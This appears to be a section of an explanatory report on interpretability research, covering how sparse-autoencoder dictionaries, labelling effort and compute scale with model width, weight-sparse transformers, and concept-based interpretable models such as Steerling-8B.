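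Published dictionaries have not grown fast enough to cover a large increase in features. For ordinary Qwen models, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes SAEs with 16 latents per dimension in every layer, which is about 33,000 latents at width 2,048, 66,000 at 4,096 and 82,000 at 5,120. An SAE with separate encoder and decoder weights has about 2d weights per latent, where d is the layer's width, so each of these SAEs has about 32d² weights, compared with about 12d² in a standard transformer layer. The SAEs for all 64 layers of the 27-billion-parameter model have about 54 billion weights, twice as many as the model. The SAEs for the 1.7-billion-parameter model also have about twice as many weights as the model, so at a fixed number of latents per dimension, the size of a dictionary grows roughly in proportion to the size of the model.

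If features multiply faster than dimensions, however, a dictionary with that ratio covers a shrinking share of them. In the growing version of the running case, 16 latents per dimension can cover at most 6.6 per cent of the features at width 4,096, and 0.26 per cent at width 16,384. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries come in the same two sizes, about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (*Beyond a Bag of Features*, 2026). Researchers chose the dictionary sizes in both collections, as they chose the number of active latents, so neither shows how many features the models have.

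The quality of the labels seems to depend less on model size. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examined whether automatically written descriptions of latents still fit when the same content appears in another language, script or wording. The main pattern was the same for Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, all using dictionaries of 16,384 latents, and for different dictionary sizes on the largest model.

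Larger layers can also hold more features that simple probes cannot read. Under the formulas of Li and colleagues, with a million features in total, readout with a common cut-off starts to fail at about 60 active features at width 4,096 and 220 at width 16,384. (The earlier figure of 46 allowed a failure rate of only 1 per cent.) Basis pursuit could work up to about 250 and 1,200 active features at those widths if the directions were known and there were no noise. A model with several hundred active features could therefore store values that are recoverable in principle but that linear probes and one-step encoders cannot read. No experiment has shown that large models do this. Linear probes do succeed on large models, so these models keep at least some important properties in a form the probes can read.

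### Geometry, compute and human attention

Suppose a researcher wants one latent for every feature in the growing version of the running case. Random directions pass the typical-case test at all three widths, so geometry does not prevent this. The requirements below are for a single layer. Labelling time assumes one minute per latent and is given in working years of 2,000 hours.

| Width | Features | Active at once | Weights in the dictionary | Text with 100 examples of an average feature | Labelling by one person |
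|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1 million | 20 | 8.2 billion | 5 million tokens | 8 years |
| 8,192 | 10 million | 40 | 164 billion | 25 million tokens | 83 years |
| 16,384 | 100 million | 80 | 3.3 trillion | 125 million tokens | 830 years |

Compute becomes the limit before text does. As the width grows fourfold, the dictionary grows four-hundredfold, because it has a hundred times as many latents and each has four times as many weights. A dictionary for one layer would then be larger than most language models. An average feature needs little text, but at the largest width, collecting 100 examples of a feature a thousand times rarer than average would take 125 billion tokens.

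More money can ease both limits, and language models can write the labels. The last step, understanding what the labelled features do together, is harder to automate. With 20 features active there are 190 pairs that might interact, and with 80 there are 3,160. Most of those pairs may not matter, but someone has to find out which do. Wider layers don't reduce this work, even if they make each feature easier to read.

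These difficulties apply to claims that need a complete dictionary, such as the claim that a model contains no dangerous feature. A monitor for one known kind of harm avoids most of them, and the results of Wu and Wei suggest such a monitor needs fewer labels on a larger model.

### Training models with less superposition

Developers could also try to train models that are easier to interpret from the start, but they may have an incentive not to. Liu and colleagues found that toy models with more superposition had lower loss at the same width, and they suggest encouraging superposition to make small models perform better.

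In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few input and output connections, which made it harder to spread one concept over many neurons.

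To measure the benefit, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right kind of quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the task loss below a target. The remaining part, called a circuit, had about one sixteenth as many connections as the equivalent circuit in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing a string had 12 components and 9 connections. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the network did depend on it.

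One circuit also led to a correct prediction about ordinary models. The network determined how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the network close a nested list with too few brackets. The network made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

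Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser made the models less capable. Widening a model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both its ability and its interpretability, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Some superposition also remained. In the circuits for harder tasks, several components often represented one concept together while also serving other functions.

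They therefore also tried to explain an existing ordinary model by training a sparse one to match it, along with maps that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to end a string with the other mark. A second edit, to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These are two edits to one four-layer model, so they show that the approach can work but not how well it would work on a large model.

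A successor, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tested whether single weights have a meaning that people can state. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models did, far more than in ordinary models. The models were again small: a coding model from the OpenAI work, a pair trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m as an ordinary model for comparison.

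Another approach takes much less compute. It leaves the weights alone and adds named concepts to the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with a library of over 33,000 concepts. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, with an extra module just before the output. The module, which accounts for 4 per cent of the parameters, splits each prediction exactly into contributions from the named concepts, from other learned concepts without names, and from a remainder. The model scored within about 10 per cent of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

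In smaller training runs covering a thousandfold range of compute, the penalty for using the module did not grow with scale. The larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied on them for more of each prediction. This counts against the view that interpretability must carry a larger penalty as models grow. But the module explains only the last step. Earlier transformer layers can still use superposition to compute the concepts, and the measurements do not show how they do so. The 33,000 concepts must also overlap, since their number is about eight times the usual width of a model this size.

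Gao and colleagues' experiments also show that interpreting a model takes a lot of human work even after superposition is greatly reduced. Each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand took a researcher roughly a day, and all three were for tasks that a beginning programmer would find trivial. Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that more capable models perform some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, people would struggle to understand how a model performs those tasks even if it had no superposition.
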